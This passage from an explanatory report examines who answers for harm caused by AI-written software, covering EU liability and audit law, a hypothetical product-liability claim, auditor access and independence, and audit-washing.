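The lender also doesn't need the same detail for every change. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners and made traceability one of eight dimensions for assessing how a company uses AI. They argue that a higher level is not always better, and that controls should suit how much authority the AI has. An agent that corrects spelling in help pages may need only an automatic log. For a change to fees, the lender could also require the engineer to fill in the last row of the table before approving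 it. At two minutes each, 1,000 sensitive changes a year would add about 33 hours of work.

The lender also has to keep the records long enough. It merged the December rule in March, so if it deletes agents' sessions after six months, it will delete this one before the rule affects any customer.

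## Settling who must answer and what an auditor may demand

Suppose the lender's schedule runs the fee job before the payments job one night, and 2,000 customers who paid on time are each charged a $25 late fee. A coding agent wrote the fee program, an automated search chose the order of the jobs, and two engineers each approved one of those parts without seeing the other part. Good records could show all of this, but they would not settle who owes the customers $50,000.

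### Tracing fault or assigning responsibility

One approach is to trace the fault to the person or company that introduced it and make them pay. This seems fair, and it puts pressure on the people who could have prevented the harm. But tracing a fault through many contributors costs far more than the $25 each customer lost. If nobody made the decision that mattered, investigators may find no culprit, or may blame the engineer who happened to click "approve".

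The alternative is to decide in advance that whoever sells or uses a system must answer for it. This works equally well with fifty contributors or none, and it fits Kroll's view that whoever puts a system to use must account for it. A company that knows it will have to pay can buy insurance, test more carefully, or refuse undocumented components.

The main objection is that the company may not control what went wrong. Davis and colleagues point out that companies building on a large supplier's model may be responsible for its failures while having little control over it. Suppose a flaw in the model affects 200 such companies. The supplier could repair it for $10,000, while working around it would cost each company $1,000, or $200,000 in total. If only the 200 companies are liable, the supplier has little reason to make the repair unless they can pass their costs back to it.

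The law can combine the two approaches by making the lender repay its customers immediately and then letting it recover the money from a supplier at fault. Companies then have to trace the fault, and they are more likely than customers to have the records and money to do so. But the lender is still left with the cost if the supplier is powerful enough to insist on a contract that excludes its liability.

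### How the AI Act divides duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, before anything goes wrong:

- The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give companies that build on it the information they need, and publish a summary of its training content.
- The provider of an AI system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. If the system is high-risk, the provider must manage its risks, test it, design it for human oversight and write the technical documentation that Annex IV describes.
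- The deployer uses the system. For a high-risk system, it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

A lender that builds a system for assessing creditworthiness and uses it on its own customers is both provider and deployer.

A company also becomes the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built if it puts its name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, the lender might buy a system that sorts customers' letters and later use it to judge who can repay a loan.

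The boundary is less clear for changes to a general-purpose model. Davis and colleagues cite research which found that the Act is ambiguous about when an integrator's changes trigger legal duties. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 suggest treating a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand letters would fall far below that threshold, as would merging two models, even though merging can remove much of a model's safety training.

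The Act doesn't guarantee an outside audit either. Providers of most high-risk systems, including those for credit, may carry out the required assessment themselves.

Lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

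The late-fee program is probably outside the Act, because an AI system under the Act has to infer how to produce its outputs, and the finished program only applies fixed rules. A lawyer could argue otherwise, since the Act's preamble excludes programs that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons" and a language model arguably defined the December rule.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a much larger share of ordinary software, because it applies to products with digital elements however their makers wrote them. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026) explains that manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, or of a severe security incident, and a full notification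 within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027 they must also meet the Act's security requirements, including drawing up a bill of materials that lists at least the direct dependencies. The Act does not cover a program that the lender writes for itself and never supplies to anyone else.

### A claim under the new Product Liability Directive

Unlike these two laws, which regulators enforce, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, is designed to compensate people who have suffered harm. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if nobody was careless, and it counts software as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that this includes cloud services but not source code by itself. Free and open-source software is exempt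 if people develop or supply it outside a business, but a company that builds it into a commercial product may still be liable.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries still give the earlier wording, "after 9 December", which was corrected in May 2026. A substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

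The customers who paid wrongful late fees couldn't claim under the directive, because it covers only injury, damage to property, the loss or corruption of data, and losses that result from these. They would have to rely on contract or consumer law. A hypothetical claim about a heating controller shows how the directive works.

Anna, who lives in Germany, buys the controller in February 2027, the same month it reaches the market. An automated search found the rule for when the boiler runs, a coding agent wrote most of the software, and another company supplies weather forecasts over the internet. During a cold week when Anna is away, the controller leaves the heating off and a pipe bursts. The water does €8,000 of damage to her floor and €3,000 to her furniture. It also destroys the €200 controller and a €1,500 computer that she uses only for work.

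She can claim €11,000. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and also the defective product itself.

Anna sues the company that sold the controller under its own name. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who "has a product designed or manufactured", so the company can't avoid liability by showing that an agent wrote the software or that nobody chose the rule. The forecasting company may also be liable if its service was defective and made the controller defective. The developer of the coding agent is harder to hold liable, because the agent produced the software but isn't a component of the controller.

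Anna has a plumber's report, weather records and a log of the temperature in her flat. If these make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. This could include the evaluator, test results and the agent's logs. If the company doesn't comply, the court will presume that the controller was defective.

According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can also order suppliers and other third parties to disclose evidence, and can have an expert examine source code without showing it to the other side, at least at first. The company may have to compile new documents from information it already holds.

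Suppose the company hands over everything, including the scores of 100,000 rejected rules, and Anna's expert still can't say why the winning rule left the heating off. Anna normally has to prove the defect and that it caused the damage, but she has two ways around this:

- If she shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage, the court will presume a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court will presume a defect, causation or both, provided she shows that what she wants presumed is likely.

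For the second route, Anna must show more than that nobody can explain the algorithm. Her expert might put an identical controller in a cold room and find that it leaves the heating off in 14 of 20 trials. Once she has established a defect, the court will also presume that it caused the burst pipe if that kind of damage is typical of the defect. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with evidence that the boiler had already broken down.

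The company can also try to show that the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This test is objective, so the company can't defend itself by showing that none of its own engineers understood the rule. A trial in freezing weather would have revealed the defect. If the defect came from a later software update, the company is still liable if the update was within its control.

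If the forecasting company is liable too, Anna can recover the full €11,000 from either company, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. This is the combined approach of assigning responsibility first and tracing fault afterwards. Contract terms can't limit what the company owes Anna, but they can protect a small software supplier from having to reimburse it.

For losses outside the directive, such as wrongful fees, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, argued that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger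 explodes. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mostly sets obligations for companies, and meeting them doesn't compensate anyone for a loss.

### Where the directive has become law

Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Until it does, people there generally can't rely on the directive in a claim against a private company.

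Many countries will miss the deadline. About two months before it, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

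The national laws will also differ, although the directive is meant to make them uniform. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the drafts differ on disclosure, non-material damage and the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. According to Eversheds Sutherland, Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of how difficult proof must be. Anna might therefore benefit from a presumption more easily in Stockholm than in Berlin.

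Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that courts will have to apply the old and new rules side by side for about ten years, because products already on the market stay under the old ones. The United Kingdom may follow the EU. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products, but the final report isn't due until late 2027.

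### Audit rules in the United States

US lawmakers have introduced several versions of a federal Algorithmic Accountability Act, but Congress has not passed one. Some narrower rules already apply. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit before an employer first uses a hiring tool and every year afterwards, according to Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question*. Employers must publish a summary, and fines run up to $1,500 per instance. California's privacy law provides for yearly cybersecurity audits of businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant risk.

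Both laws can apply to a company that has never trained a model. They apply based on what the company does with the software or data, regardless of whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The California audit could cover the lender's systems, but the auditor would be looking for security weaknesses and might well ignore a mistaken fee.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. A lenient certifier could therefore have left injured people without compensation. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires. Neither bill was aimed at ordinary software, even software that an AI wrote.

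The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers only the companies that signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so an outside auditor can't use it to demand access in court.

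### What each kind of access shows

In most cases, then, the lender's auditor can demand only what her contract allows. She has to decide how much access to ask for, and each level lets her draw different conclusions about the December rule:

| Access | What she can do | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send the program payments with dates and balances of her choice | How it treats the payments she tried |
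| Internal access | Read the code and settings, and run altered copies | Which conditions lead to a waiver, and whether a repair works |
| Documents and staff | Read the request, logs and contracts, and question people | Whether anyone chose the rule, and whether anyone understands it |

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit needs more than queries. As Cen and Alur summarise the argument, an auditor who can only query a system struggles to understand it as a whole and can't study its components separately. Simple tests may mislead her, methods that explain a system from its outputs are limited, and she can't say how to repair any fault she finds.

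Cen and Alur think queries are often enough for an audit, though they accept that more access allows a deeper one. They compare a query audit to a crash test, which shows how a car behaves in a collision without anyone inspecting every part. An auditor can measure how often a model makes mistakes, or whether it treats two groups differently, without learning the company's secrets. The same test still works after the company retrains the model.

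Two models trained on the same data can behave very differently, so an auditor can't judge a model from its training data alone. But internal documents can reveal choices that outputs don't. Facebook's system for ranking posts once gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally spread more emotional content. An auditor who had seen that number could have asked Facebook to justify it.

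This dispute is mainly about trained models, whose weights are hard to read. Internal access is more useful for machine-written code such as the fee program, because an auditor can read its rules directly.

Whatever her level of access, the auditor also has to confirm that she was given the version in use. She can do this by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the program's files that change if anyone alters the files.

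Readers of an audit report need to know how much access the auditor had. In January 2026 AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes audits of AI companies, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. Level 1 resembles the outside testing that leading companies already commission, with limited time and access. At level 4, auditors would verify a company's claims continuously, using methods that could withstand attempts to deceive them, so that governments could rely on the results in a treaty. Although AVERI designed the levels for the most advanced AI developers, an auditor of the lender could borrow the idea and state at the top of her report that she had, say, the source code and two interviews but no access to the rented model.

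Even generous access can mislead an auditor if the company controls it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from other industries. One analysis found that audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients rated the wards cleaner during inspection periods. The lender's auditor should therefore choose the files and interviewees herself, and give little notice.

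Auditing is harder for outsiders without a contract. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook ordered New York University researchers to stop studying its advertising, and that Instagram threatened auditors at the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that picks and pays its auditor can replace her with a more agreeable one. Raji and colleagues cite the best evidence that this matters, a two-year randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors reported more accurately when a central fund, rather than the factories they inspected, paid them. The trial also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their readings, so payment alone may not explain the improvement.

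Other evidence in their review supports this. Car owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones. Emissions testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with places they had inspected before.

It is less clear that companies should have to change auditors regularly. A new auditor may notice things the previous one had stopped seeing, but has to learn the system from the beginning. Studies of rotation in financial auditing have had mixed results. According to Cen and Alur, the EU's Digital Services Act lets the same firm audit an online platform for up to ten years in a row, but bars it from selling the platform other services in the year before or after an audit.

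Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. They also propose a board to oversee auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed.

These findings probably apply to software, since the auditor has the same reasons to please her client. The problem may be worse for software because few people will ever repeat an audit of the lender's code, whereas an inspector can measure a factory's emissions again. An oversight board could repeat a random sample of audits, or plant known defects and see which auditors find them.

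### When a weak audit does harm

A poor audit can be worse than none if people trust it. Suppose 30 of 100 lenders have a serious fault in their fee software. A strict auditor catches 80% of these faults and a lenient one catches 20%, and neither fails a sound system:

| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Sound systems passed | 70 | 70 |
| Faulty systems passed | 6 | 24 |
| Share of passed systems that are faulty | 8% | 26% |

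Without any audit, 30% of the systems would be faulty, so customers learn almost nothing from a pass by the lenient auditor. But it looks the same as a pass by the strict auditor, and lenders with something to hide have a reason to choose the lenient one.

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing" and gives an example from privacy. Companies that settle with the US Federal Trade Commission often have to commission outside assessments, which may measure them only against their own goals. One assessment suggested that Google had complied perfectly, although courts had ruled against its services during the same period. Some of those rulings suggested that Google had broken wiretapping law.

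A company can also misuse an auditing method designed in good faith. Raji and colleagues note that the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate" across all groups under a method developed by the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not cover how Clearview had obtained people's photographs, the subject of several legal actions.

A tough auditor is not enough if the company can ignore her. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the 89-page final report severely criticised its decisions. The company promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all of them, and nobody could force it to adopt them. Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color of Change called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle". The lender's auditor could ask for a contract that lets her publish her findings without the lender's approval and gives the lender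 90 days to repair each fault or explain publicly why it won't.
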